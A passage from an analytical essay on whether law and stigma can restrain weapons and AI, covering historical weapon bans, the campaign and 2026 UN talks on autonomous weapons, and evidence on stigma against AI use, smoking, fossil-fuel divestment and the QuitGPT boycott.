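Eight cases chosen for their contrasts can't be used to measure how much law or stigma contributes. The biggest complication is how useful each weapon is. A weapon that armies hardly need is easy to condemn and to ban, so stigma and law can both look effective when armies had little reason to use the weapon anyway. The table contains no lasting ban on a weapon that was highly useful and aroused only weak aversion. Drawing on a wider history, Trabucco similarly concludes that attempts to ban a technology usually collapse once it becomes central to military power. The recent withdrawals from the landmine treaty also fit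 this pattern.

However, a weapon can become more useful as armies develop it, practise with it and learn what it can do. A ban or a stigma discourages that development and practice. Gas might have become more useful if officers had been keener to build their plans around it. So where armies seem to have ignored a weapon because it was useless, the stigma may be part of the reason.

Law and stigma also tend to develop together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The horror of the First World War, for example, produced both the Geneva Protocol and much of the disgust at gas. The bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers come closest to showing what law can do alone, but states lost little by giving up either weapon. They would have to give up far more under a ban on advanced AI, and nothing in the table suggests that law could get them to do so without inspections, fear of the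 technology or both.

### Are early rules worth having if they fail?

Blinding lasers raise the question of when to regulate a weapon. In a seminar at the University of Oxford, the political scientist Neil Renic distinguished between regulating a weapon before it is used in battle, while its use is limited, and after it has become common. Early regulators have no victims to show the public, and they have to guess how the technology will develop. The drafters of the 1899 gas ban, for example, overlooked the possibility of releasing gas from cylinders.

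Supporters of early rules reply that even a failed rule can serve as a template. The 1868 agreement on exploding bullets gave delegates a precedent for banning expanding ones, and later for banning weapons that leave fragments X-rays can't detect. Armies ignored the first ban on gas, but it had already marked gas as a weapon that needed a special excuse, and governments returned to the idea in 1925 and 1993. Governments never adopted the 1923 bombing rules, but the League of Nations drew on them to condemn air raids in the 1930s, and a Tokyo court cited them in 1963 when it judged the atomic bombings. In 1977 governments finally agreed on formal rules to protect civilians from air attack.

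This argument is hard to disprove, because its supporters can count almost any failure as preparation for a later success. Bombing is also a discouraging example. The article *most humane of all weapons* argues that air forces adopted the language of sparing civilians but changed its meaning, so that the norm came to concern how precisely they choose targets instead of how many civilians they harm. In *Ending the Normalisation of Civilian Harm from Explosive Weapons*, Boillot (2025) told a meeting in Costa Rica that attacks on towns and cities were increasing and that warring parties were disregarding the law.

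The template argument works better for gas and bullets, where the world could survive the early failures and later governments tightened the original rule. An early rule on AI could be just as valuable if its first failures were small, such as a few illegal deepfakes. It would be much less valuable against a system that nobody could control, because a single violation might leave no later governments to improve the rule.

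## Autonomous weapons: can a capability without clear edges be stigmatised or banned?

Governments banned blinding lasers before any army had fielded them. In 2013 campaigners set out to do the same with autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Their campaign is the longest-running attempt to restrict an AI capability. From the start, campaigners have used both stigma and law, calling the weapons disgraceful and demanding a treaty against them. By December 2026 most of the world's governments had voted for their cause at the UN, but there was still no treaty.

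### A campaign without victims

Academics were the first to warn about autonomous weapons, and some of them founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009. Governments paid little attention until Human Rights Watch took up the subject and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began work in 2013. By May 2020 the campaign had 160 member organisations in 66 countries. Members of the CCW, the UN convention in which talks on a landmine ban had failed, started discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and handed the work to a formal expert group, which first met in 2017.

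Unlike the landmine campaign, the campaign against autonomous weapons had no known casualties to cite, so it had to make people afraid of something they had never seen. It called the weapons "killer robots", a name anyone could understand. The Future of Life Institute, which shared the campaign's aims but did not belong to it, produced the short film *Slaughterbots* with advice from Stuart Russell. The film shows swarms of small drones hunting people down. Tens of thousands of people, many of them AI and robotics researchers, signed open letters. In a poll that the campaign publicised in 2019, 73 per cent of European respondents favoured a ban.

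The publicity also did some damage. News stories routinely showed a picture of the Terminator, and Russell eventually asked journalists to stop mentioning the films. According to the politics blog Duck of Minerva, campaigners at first said that autonomous weapons generally did not exist yet, which helped governments that wanted to dismiss regulation as premature. Campaigners then pointed to weapons already in service, such as robotic sentry guns, certain air defences and loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find a target.

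### No injury, no image and no category

In 2020 the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argued that the campaign was copying earlier successful campaigns whose approach didn't suit autonomous weapons. (Frank Sauer is not the Sauer who studied the nuclear ban treaty with Reveraert.) They compared autonomous weapons with landmines and blinding lasers.

| | Landmines | Blinding lasers | Autonomous weapons |
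|---|---|---|---|
| **What the rule is about** | A recognisable device | A device built to blind | A function that almost any weapon can have |
| **Typical injury** | Lost feet and legs | Permanent blindness | None of their own |
| **What people picture** | Photographs of amputees | Going blind, which anyone can imagine | Robots from films |
| **Legal principle at stake** | Weapons must distinguish civilians from combatants | Weapons must not cause unnecessary suffering | Human control, which was not yet a binding rule |
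| **Governments in the lead** | Canada | Sweden and France | None in 2020 |

Most of the difficulty comes from the first row. Two drones could come from the same factory with the same camera, motor and explosive, but only one needs a person to approve each strike. They look the same in the air and leave the same wreckage and wounds. A single drone could even switch between the two modes during a flight. Link and Phelan found that stigma requires people to separate a disgraceful thing from an ordinary one, which an observer can't do here.

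Some autonomy in weapons is old and widely accepted. Laurent Gisel, who heads the weapons unit at the Red Cross, told AFP that warships have long carried systems that fire automatically at incoming missiles, with sailors supervising but not approving each shot. He also counts anti-personnel mines as autonomous weapons, according to Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*. A campaign against all autonomy in weapons would therefore have to condemn ships' missile defences as well as the drones in *Slaughterbots*.

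Campaigners also lacked an established law that the weapons clearly broke. They argued at first that a machine can't tell a soldier from a civilian, the same charge that had worked against mines. The charge was weaker against autonomous weapons because an AI system, unlike a mine, might learn to tell them apart.

Rosert and Sauer proposed three changes to the campaign: arguing from human dignity, asking for a duty of human control instead of a ban on a category of weapon, and challenging the CCW's practice of deciding everything by consensus. These proposals have since had quite different levels of success.

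### Arguing from human dignity

According to the dignity argument, a machine wrongs the people it kills even if it picks its targets perfectly, because it treats them as data and nobody has judged that they should die. This objection's main advantage over the argument about mistakes is that better software can't remove it. Rosert and Sauer also expected the public to react to it more viscerally.

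Campaigners had already begun to move in this direction, and others joined them. Gisel says that weapons aimed at people reduce human beings to data. In 2023 Egypt's representative told a General Assembly committee that even an algorithm that can work out what is legal can never determine what is ethical, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. In 2025 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called machines that can kill without human control "morally repugnant", WZDM reported.

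A weakness of the dignity argument is that an artillery shell doesn't consider its victims either. Defenders can reply that a gunner chose to fire at that place and is responsible for that choice. But then their objection is to the lack of a human decision, and a commander who launches an autonomous drone has also made a decision. Accepting the dignity argument also means rejecting such a weapon even if it would kill fewer civilians, and the survey experiments suggest that many people might accept a precise machine.

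The dignity argument has lost support in the legal text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes how delegates deleted the reference to ethical considerations from the expert group's report in September 2026, after Russia, the United States and other states insisted on changes. Delegates also narrowed the report's scope from international law as a whole to international humanitarian law, the body of rules for armed conflict. That leaves out human rights law, on which the dignity argument partly relies.

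### Requiring human control

The second proposal would impose a duty of human control on anyone who carries out an attack, whatever weapon they use. It therefore wouldn't need to define a category of forbidden weapons, as a ban must.

This idea has gone furthest. The expert group spent 30 days in formal meetings between 2024 and 2026, working from a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. The version of December 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and the group adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026. In den Bosch summarised the agreed elements for delegates the following week, in a session transcribed in United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*:

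- a working description of a lethal autonomous weapon;
- a statement that humanitarian law applies, with related prohibitions and regulations;
- a requirement of control and human judgement, with some detail on how people exercise them;
- measures to reduce risk at different stages of a weapon's life;
- measures on responsibility and accountability.

The description is based on what a system can do. In den Bosch told delegates on the last day that the group had considered definitions based on a weapon's intended purpose or main function and had not adopted them, according to a United Nations transcript. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. Defining weapons by capability prevents a manufacturer from escaping the rules by calling its drone a surveillance tool. But it also covers many weapons that nobody proposes to ban, so a prohibition needs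 other clauses to separate the acceptable weapons from the unacceptable ones.

Those clauses add little to existing law. The December draft from the CCW Group of Governmental Experts, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), would bar states from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that can't comply with humanitarian law, except for small numbers kept for training and countermeasures. It would also prohibit using autonomous weapons to attack civilians. Attacking civilians is already illegal with any weapon, and so is using a weapon that can't comply with the law. Restating such rules can be useful, but it doesn't settle whether a particular drone may hunt for soldiers unsupervised.

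The September cuts further weakened the duty of control. Delegates removed references to design and development, and to a weapon's predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The ICRC (2026) had argued in August that requirements of this kind would help put the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice. They also matter for control, because a commander who can't predict what a weapon will strike doesn't control it merely by starting it, and investigators who can't trace its decisions can't find out whether anyone controlled it. In den Bosch maintained that the final text still requires people to be able to understand a weapon's use and likely effects.

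States could agree on human control partly because each remained free to decide what control meant. Russia told the September meeting that control was important and that governments should choose its forms and methods for themselves. Türkiye accepted the report on the understanding that control sets no new legal standard, doesn't require constant supervision and lets a weapon act within limits a person approved beforehand. The United States had sought flexibility on human judgement, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

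The Red Cross would draw a sharper line by banning autonomous weapons whose effects their users can't predict and those designed or used to target people directly, and regulating the rest. In The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns*, the ICRC's Cordula Droege calls these limits red lines and says the aim is not to ban every autonomous weapon. The rule "no machine may target a person" has the simplicity that Schelling admired in "no gas", and it doesn't ban warship defences. But compliance would be hard to check, since a drone's targets are set in its software, and the rule would allow an autonomous attack on a truck with people inside. Even so, letting a machine target people is probably the use of autonomous weapons that the public could most easily learn to find shameful.

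### Going round the consensus rule

Rosert and Sauer's third proposal was for the CCW to vote. They argued that the convention doesn't necessarily require consensus, which is the custom in Geneva, but the custom has been decisive. At the December 2021 review conference, most states wanted to negotiate binding rules. Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for stopping them, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). A year later, the Stop Killer Robots campaign called the convention deadlocked. In 2023, shortly after Guterres and the president of the Red Cross had asked for a finished treaty by 2026, the convention's members gave the expert group three more years and again told it to work by consensus. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) described this as the lowest common denominator.

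Support for new law grew over the same period. About 30 CCW members backed the campaign's call in 2020. By September 2026, 76 states wanted to negotiate binding rules, including 70 of the convention's 128 members, so a majority vote might have opened negotiations. The vote would not have bound the states that lost it, because a government has to accept each CCW protocol separately, but it would have produced a text for the others to join.

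The CCW still decides by consensus, so supporters went to the UN General Assembly, where a simple majority can pass a resolution. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a first resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The United States voted in favour and China abstained (*Large majority against killer robots*, 2023). The committee passed a second resolution in 2024 by 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions. That resolution arranged talks in New York open to every state (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, 2024). In December 2025 the full Assembly adopted a third by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025).

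In October 2026 the committee approved a fourth resolution with the support of 163 states. Anews reports that the Red Cross describes it as a call to negotiate an instrument. That goes well beyond the 2023 resolution, and almost as many states supported it. But these resolutions aren't binding, and a government gives up little by voting for one. The United States supported the first resolution but three years later opposed a mandate to negotiate binding rules.

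### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW holds a review conference every five years, and the seventh began in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots wanted a new protocol within a year, according to Human Rights Watch (2026).

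Russia's procedural objections forced several formal meetings to be cancelled that week, and the final talks ran past four in the morning on Saturday 21 November, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The article names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding commitments. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said participants settled on "develop" instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. English reports of the mandate, however, give the word as "elaborate".

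Under the agreement, the expert group will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol or something much weaker. The same procedural disputes prevented the conference from reviewing how states were carrying out the convention's existing rules. Anews also reports a complaint from Stop Killer Robots that delegates shut observers and civil society out of many discussions.

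Thöni and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, both called the result a "significant achievement". Nakamitsu conceded that Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of the year, but said one was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Beatrice Fihn, who led the campaign for the nuclear ban treaty and now runs the advocacy group Lex International, said governments were "pushing the can down the road for two more years", according to Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

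The mandates support both views. In 2021 the CCW's members told the expert group to consider proposals and elaborate "possible measures". In 2023 they asked for "elements of an instrument", and in 2026 for an instrument. Each mandate went further than the last, but at this pace governments would only begin arguing about legal force in 2028, fifteen years after the campaign began. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told reporters that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

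Supporters could also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions did. Rosert and Sauer advised against this in 2020 because too few states were committed and no government had taken the lead, as Canada and Norway had in those cases. They cited a rule of thumb that a norm spreads by itself once about a third of all states, including some influential ones, support it. The 76 states of September 2026 are more than a third, and Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 in favour of a treaty during the November conference. Norway went ahead on cluster munitions when only 25 states had backed the declaration that preceded its talks. There is still no government willing to host the negotiations and accept the diplomatic consequences. Russia has already said that discussing the subject in other forums would be counterproductive.

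A treaty without the main military powers would have to influence them through their reputations, and the lack of clear edges again makes this harder. Allies can't easily see whether an American drone chose its own target, whereas they can see whether American troops have laid mines.

### What armies have been doing meanwhile

Publicly documented cases of fully autonomous attacks are few and disputed. In the best-known case, a UN panel reported in March 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted retreating fighters in Libya without direct human control. Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2023), in *Prospects for the global governance of autonomous weapons*, point out that nobody could verify which mode the drones were in. The manufacturer's chief executive said a Kargu-2 can't select and attack a target unless an operator pushes the button.

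In March 2026, a Reuters article carried by ThePrint reported mounting concern over semi-autonomous, AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza. Texas Public Radio reports that, according to activists, armies have in a few instances used drones that can strike independently, but haven't deployed them widely. Campaigners say reports of use are growing. Both accounts could be true, because public information often doesn't establish how far a person was involved in a given attack. Video of a drone strike, for example, can look the same whether the operator chose the target or the drone found it.

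The political scientists Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argue that norms come from what armies repeatedly do as well as from what diplomats write. They think that looking for the first true killer robot misses what has already changed. Bode and Huelss (2017) drew attention to "procedural norms", an organisation's own standards for doing a job properly, such as speed, endurance and reliability. A weapon that reacts faster than a person meets these standards better, so officers have a professional reason to remove the person. Drones became a preferred American weapon in much this way. When procedural norms conflict with legal and ethical ones, Bode and Huelss expect the procedural norms to prevail.

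Bode and her colleagues draw their best evidence from air defence. Armed forces have added automation to these systems since the Second World War. Operators may now see a list of targets that the system has already chosen and have only a short time to veto an attack. Research on how people work with machines suggests that operators have real control only if they understand roughly how the system reaches its decisions, know what is happening around it, and have the chance to question its output. Bode and her colleagues conclude that air-defence operators often can't meet these conditions. The operators' role has become both smaller and more complicated, and armed forces have come to treat this as normal without any government announcing it.

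Governments can also narrow the definition of an autonomous weapon. In August 2017 Britain's defence ministry described an autonomous system as one able to understand "higher-level intent" and choose its own course of action, which no weapon could do at the time. Britain could therefore declare that it had no armed autonomous aircraft and didn't intend to develop any, while remaining free to build machines that many engineers would call autonomous. It also promised that a person would always be involved in "setting appropriate parameters". Bode and Huelss asked whether a programmer writing the targeting software would satisfy that promise.

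If they are right, delay could weaken an eventual treaty. One drafted in 2028 might base its idea of adequate human control on what armies already do, so that a few seconds to press a veto button would count as compliance. Law is still worth pursuing on this view, and in 2023 Bode and her colleagues urged willing states to start a separate process, even without China, Russia and the United States. Military practice doesn't always set the norm either. Public horror stopped Eisenhower's planners from normalising small nuclear weapons, but people can't be horrified by a change to an operator's screen if they never hear about it.

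### Has any government behaved differently?

The campaign has changed what governments talk about. Diplomats credit it with putting autonomous weapons on the UN's arms control agenda, and even Russia, which sees no need for new rules, says that human control matters. The Kargu-2's maker denied that its drone had acted autonomously. Like governments' efforts to hide their use of mercenaries, the denial suggests that the conduct carries some stigma. But the company may simply have been protecting its sales, since armies don't want to buy a drone they can't control.

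The evidence that militaries have changed their conduct is much weaker. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons dates from 2012, the year before the campaign began, so the campaign didn't prompt it. Bode and her colleagues found that the main developers were increasing their investment. If armies have so far held back from using autonomous weapons widely, unreliable technology explains this at least as well as stigma does, since commanders have good reason to distrust a weapon that might hit friendly troops.

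A cancelled programme, like the Pentagon's research on blinding lasers, would be better evidence, but no comparable cancellation of an autonomous weapon is widely known. Internal records could also help, as they helped Tannenwald study the nuclear taboo, but documents about today's drones may stay secret for decades. Companies' refusals to supply an army are easier to observe, and such a refusal was one of the issues in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

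The most telling test would come from combat. An autonomous drone is most valuable when the enemy jams the radio link to its operator, because a remotely controlled drone is then useless. If an army had drones that could finish such an attack alone, had found them reliable, and still ordered its troops to leave that mode switched off against human targets, the order would be hard to explain by anything except law or stigma. Outsiders could confirm such restraint only from the drones' records of who or what had selected each target. The provisions that delegates deleted in September included a traceability requirement, which would have made these records much easier to demand.

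## Can stigma hold when benefits are widespread and use is constant?

An army can leave a drone's autonomous mode switched off for years without any civilian missing it, but many people would miss their chatbot within a day. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026 and over 100 million paying customers, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Google reports about a billion monthly users for Gemini, and Meta reports about the same for its assistant (TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*). The taboos on gas and nuclear weapons never had to survive regular civilian use on this scale, and there are three reasons to doubt that a stigma on AI could.

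Repetition makes behaviour seem normal. This helped the nuclear taboo, because not using the bomb became a habit. With AI, repetition works against the stigma, because each day of use makes the next day's use less remarkable. People also send more messages to ChatGPT each day the longer they have had it, according to OpenAI.

The people who would have to do the shaming also benefit from AI. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2026) used online experiments to estimate how much Americans would need to be paid to give up generative AI. The value to users was far greater than the industry's estimated American revenue, so most of the gains go to the public rather than the companies. Frequent users valued it most. Critics are often users too. *The PR Backlash to Big Tech's Villain Era*, an essay on why the public distrusts AI companies, is by a consultant who uses ChatGPT and Claude at work and at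 home.

Most use is also private. Neighbours can't see a question typed into a phone, and a colleague who receives a polished email can only guess how the sender wrote it. In Goffman's terms, most AI users are discreditable, meaning they would lose standing only if somebody found out.

### Expected shame for a user and a developer

To illustrate how much privacy matters, suppose a user gains 1 from each use of a stigmatised AI tool and loses 20 if someone notices and shames them. A developer gains 1,000 from building a stigmatised capability and loses 2,000 if the public finds out.

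| | User | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Gain** | 1 | 1,000 |
| **Loss if shamed** | 20 | 2,000 |
| **Chance of detection** | 2 per cent | 60 per cent |
| **Expected loss** | 0.4 | 1,200 |
| **Decision** | Carries on | Stops |
| **Break-even chance of detection** | 5 per cent | 50 per cent |

The expected loss is the loss multiplied by the chance of detection, and the break-even chance is the gain divided by the loss. If detected, the user loses 20 times the gain and the developer only twice the gain, but the user carries on because hardly anyone notices.

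The result depends heavily on the chance of detection. A large company has employees who talk, customers who test its products and journalists who follow it, so a 60 per cent chance is plausible for something it sells. That figure is much less plausible for a model that only its own staff use. At 40 per cent, the developer's expected loss is only 800, so it builds.

The developer's gain matters just as much. If the capability were worth 2,000, even certain exposure would only cancel the gain. Both calculations assume that people and firms weigh average gains against average losses. A student who could be expelled might stop at a much lower chance of detection, because losing 200 instead of 20 raises the expected loss from 0.4 to 4 when the chance of detection is 2 per cent.

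Shaming may also weaken as use spreads. Suppose only non-users shame people, so a user who is caught loses 20 when nobody else uses the tool, 10 when half the population does and 2 when nine in ten do. The break-even chance of detection then rises from 5 per cent to 10 per cent and then to 50 per cent.

This can produce a tipping point. At a 10 per cent chance of detection, the first users would expect to lose 2 for a gain of 1, so nobody would start. If more than half of people used the tool anyway, the expected loss would fall below 1 and everyone else would have a reason to join them. The same stigma could therefore keep a new technology from catching on but fail to reduce the use of one that is already widespread.

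A developer might escape in the same way, since its penalty comes from a public that now uses its products. At a 60 per cent chance of detection, the penalty must exceed about 1,667 to deter the developer, so stigma stops working if the penalty shrinks by more than a sixth. On these figures, it is better to aim stigma at developers, as Miller does with his chokepoints, but only while enough people will still condemn them.

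### How smoking lost its respectability

Smoking is the most encouraging precedent for campaigners, because it was common, enjoyable and respectable before it became disreputable. In 1965 about 42 per cent of American adults smoked, including in offices, aeroplanes and hospitals. By 2023 the figure was about 11 per cent.

Shame can't have started this decline. The US Surgeon General reported in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer, and by 1980 the share of people who smoked had fallen to about a third, although smoking was still acceptable almost everywhere. Many people stopped because they feared for their own health. Disapproval grew during the 1980s, when researchers found that smoke also harmed those nearby, such as colleagues and children, so smoking no longer seemed to be only the smoker's own business.

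The effect of tax is the easiest to measure. Economists commonly estimate that in rich countries a 10 per cent rise in the price of cigarettes cuts consumption by about 4 per cent. Roughly half of the reduction comes from people quitting or never starting, and the rest from smokers buying fewer cigarettes.

Smoke-free rules also reduced smoking, at least at work. In 2002, Fichtenberg and Glantz reviewed 26 workplace studies and found that a complete ban lowered the share of employees who smoked by about 4 percentage points. Those who still smoked had about three fewer cigarettes a day. Later research on national bans has been less consistent about whether they reduce the number of smokers, though the bans clearly reduced other people's exposure to smoke.

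Nobody has a comparable figure for the effect of shame, because disapproval grew alongside the taxes and bans and researchers can't assign it at random. Some smokers who feel judged try harder to quit. Others hide the habit, even from their doctors, or feel worse about themselves and relapse. Shame probably reduced smoking mostly by making the taxes and bans popular enough to pass. The bans then sent smokers out to the pavement, and seeing them there made smoking look even stranger to everyone else.

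Stigma against smoking faced few of the difficulties that AI presents. Smoke is easy to see and smell, so people nearby almost always noticed it. Most adults didn't smoke even in 1965, so a majority could condemn the habit without giving anything up. And most smokers tell pollsters that they would like to stop, whereas few people who use a chatbot for paperwork are trying to quit. Even with these advantages, the change took half a century, and about 1.2 billion people worldwide still used tobacco in 2024.

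The argument about second-hand smoke would be the most useful part of this history for campaigners to copy, but it doesn't fit the danger from advanced AI. If campaigners could show that ordinary AI use harms identifiable bystanders, users would find it harder to call their use a private matter. But someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe doesn't make a biological attack noticeably more likely.

### Fossil fuels and the campaign to sell the shares

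Fossil fuels are a closer comparison to AI because nearly everyone benefits from them, including the people who campaign against them. Since about 2011, students and climate activists have tried to stigmatise fossil-fuel producers by persuading universities, churches and pension funds to sell their shares in them. More than 1,600 institutions, with total assets of over $40 trillion, have made some commitment to do so, but the fossil-fuel shares they sold were a small fraction of those assets.

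Divestment has had only a slight effect on share prices. As with the makers of nuclear weapons, other investors can buy whatever the funds sell, so the price stays down only if those buyers demand a discount. Any discount has been hard to see beside the effect of oil prices. ExxonMobil's shares rose by about 80 per cent in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, although the divestment campaign was in its second decade. In 2013, the Oxford researchers Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury had predicted that the sales themselves would do little and that the main threat to the companies was stigma, which could deter lenders, staff and politicians.

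Lenders did respond, mainly over coal. Many banks and insurers have stopped financing new coal mines, which depend on loans and insurance far more than a big oil company does. After dozens of banks ruled out lending to the Carmichael mine in Australia, its Indian owner, Adani, announced in 2018 that it would pay for the mine itself. It planned to dig 10 to 15 million tonnes a year at first, instead of the 60 million once proposed. The stigma made the mine much smaller, but Adani still opened it, and exports began around the start of 2022.

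World coal production reached a record of about 9 billion tonnes in 2024, and oil consumption was also at a record. American and European power companies burned much less coal, but mostly because gas and renewable energy had become cheaper and governments had tightened pollution rules. Nobody can observe what production would have been without the campaign, and it might have been higher still. Even so, people kept heating their homes and driving to work, so the fuel always had buyers and financing.

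AI developers are probably better placed than coal mines to withstand this kind of pressure. Mediasat puts OpenAI's revenue at $10 billion a quarter and Anthropic's at $17 billion. But they still need a great deal of outside money to build data centres, so losing major lenders could slow them as it slowed Carmichael.

### The stigma that AI users already face

People already look down on one another for using AI. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants. In one, 1,215 people read descriptions of employees who had help from AI, help from a colleague or no help. Participants rated the AI users as lazier, less competent and less diligent than the other two groups, whatever the employee's age, sex or job.

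Other experiments have found the same penalty for identical work. *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,026 engineers judged the same piece of code. Those who thought its author had used AI rated the author's competence 9 per cent lower. In research by the software company Atlassian, American office workers were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend a colleague for a prominent project if that colleague had disclosed using AI.

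These participants judged people they had never met, and nobody's job depended on their opinions. A field experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026) is better evidence about behaviour. Almog hired 450 American freelancers to sort images with the help of AI recommendations. An evaluator's report would help to decide who got further work at double the pay. Some freelancers knew that the evaluator would see only their accuracy, while others knew that the evaluator would also see how often they changed an answer to match the AI's.

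Freelancers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5 per cent of cases when the evaluator could not see them do so, and in 26.2 per cent when the evaluator could. Their accuracy also fell, from 79.1 to 76.4 per cent. They had good reason to worry about how evaluators would see them. Almog later asked returning workers to act as evaluators, and they penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer, even though their pay depended on picking accurate partners.

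So stigma does change what AI users do. But these freelancers cut their reliance on AI by only about a seventh, even though they knew the evaluator would see how much they relied on it. In ordinary life, people are much less likely to be seen using AI. The stigma also discouraged the freelancers from taking good advice, which is a poor result for anyone who wants stigma to prevent harm.

Many people respond by hiding their use. A survey led by Melbourne Business School covered more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries, 58 per cent of whom used AI at work. TechInformed reports that 57 per cent of employees in the survey admitted hiding their use of AI and presenting AI-generated work as their own. The survey ended in January 2025, and habits may have changed since. Atlassian found that roughly three in four American office workers are open with managers and colleagues about using AI, though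 they may still hide that they used it for a particular report.

Students also seem to hide their AI use. In an anonymous survey of 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago, about 60 per cent said they used AI, but respondents thought about 90 per cent of their peers did. The researchers, Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas, suspect that shame led students to under-report their own use. The Hechinger Report gives another possible explanation, that students overestimate how much their peers use AI, as they often do with drinking. Even if stigma drives students to hide their AI use, it doesn't make that use seem rare, and students who think nearly everyone uses AI have less reason to abstain.

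Shame can persist even where the rules allow AI. *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026) reports that many of the computing students interviewed were frustrated with themselves after using AI in ways their course allowed. One felt "caught red-handed" when a neighbour noticed. Professionals describe similar feelings in interviews that Anthropic (2025) conducted using its own AI. Of 1,000 people in a general sample of occupations, 69 per cent mentioned the stigma of using AI at work, while 86 per cent said that AI saved them time. Like the user in the sum, they kept using it despite the disapproval.

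Some evidence suggests that the stigma weakens as use spreads. The journalist Eric Dolan's article *People who use AI may pay a social price* (2025) describes the hiring experiment by Reif and her colleagues. Participants who didn't use AI tended to prefer candidates who didn't either, whereas frequent users tended to prefer candidates who used it daily. The penalty also disappeared when the job clearly suited AI. But familiarity may not always weaken the stigma. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent. Younger participants, who might be expected to know the technology best, reacted more strongly.

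All of this disapproval concerns laziness, dishonesty or weak judgement, not the danger that AI might help someone build a biological weapon. People could become comfortable with AI-written email and still be horrified by an AI that helps poisoners. They could also keep looking down on AI-written email without being troubled by dangerous capabilities. The present stigma gives campaigners against those capabilities little to build on.

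### Boycotts

A consumer boycott is meant to turn private disapproval into a loss for the developer. The largest so far, QuitGPT, grew rapidly after OpenAI agreed in late February 2026 to supply AI for a classified Pentagon network. Anthropic had just refused a similar arrangement because it wanted guarantees against mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

The immediate reaction was strong. American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app nearly quadrupled in a day on 28 February, according to Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026), and downloads fell by 13 per cent. Downloads of Anthropic's Claude rose by 51 per cent the same day, and it soon reached the top of Apple's App Store, according to Fortune (2026). The boycott's organisers claimed more than 2.5 million participants within about a week. This total includes people who only pledged to stop using ChatGPT or shared news of the boycott online,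 according to KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026).

Even on the organisers' count, participants were about 0.3 per cent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. If all of them had cancelled a $20 monthly subscription for a year, OpenAI would have lost $600 million. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at more than $20 billion in late 2025, so the loss would have been at most 3 per cent of revenue.

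The effect lasted some weeks. Uninstalls were 413 per cent higher in March than a year earlier, and 132 per cent higher in April (Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026)). Part of that increase came from growth, because the app had 62 per cent more monthly users in May than a year before, according to TechSpot. Adjusted for that growth, the uninstall rate was about three times the previous year's in March, but only about 40 per cent higher in April.

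The total number of users kept rising, as OpenAI's announcements show:

| Date in 2026 | ChatGPT's weekly users |
|---|---|
| February, when the boycott took off | More than 900 million |
| Late August | More than 1 billion |
| September–October | 1.2 billion |

The figures come from IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). The boycott didn't reverse ChatGPT's growth, though ChatGPT might have grown faster without it.

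In *Opusťte ChatGPT*, Rutger Bregman (2026), a historian who promoted QuitGPT, says he uses AI tools every day and asks readers to switch to another company's rather than give up AI. He argues that boycotts succeed when they are narrow and easy, like the 2023 Bud Light boycott, which only required drinkers to pick a different beer. That is good advice for punishing one company, but it also means that the boycott moved demand to a competitor that was building equally powerful models.

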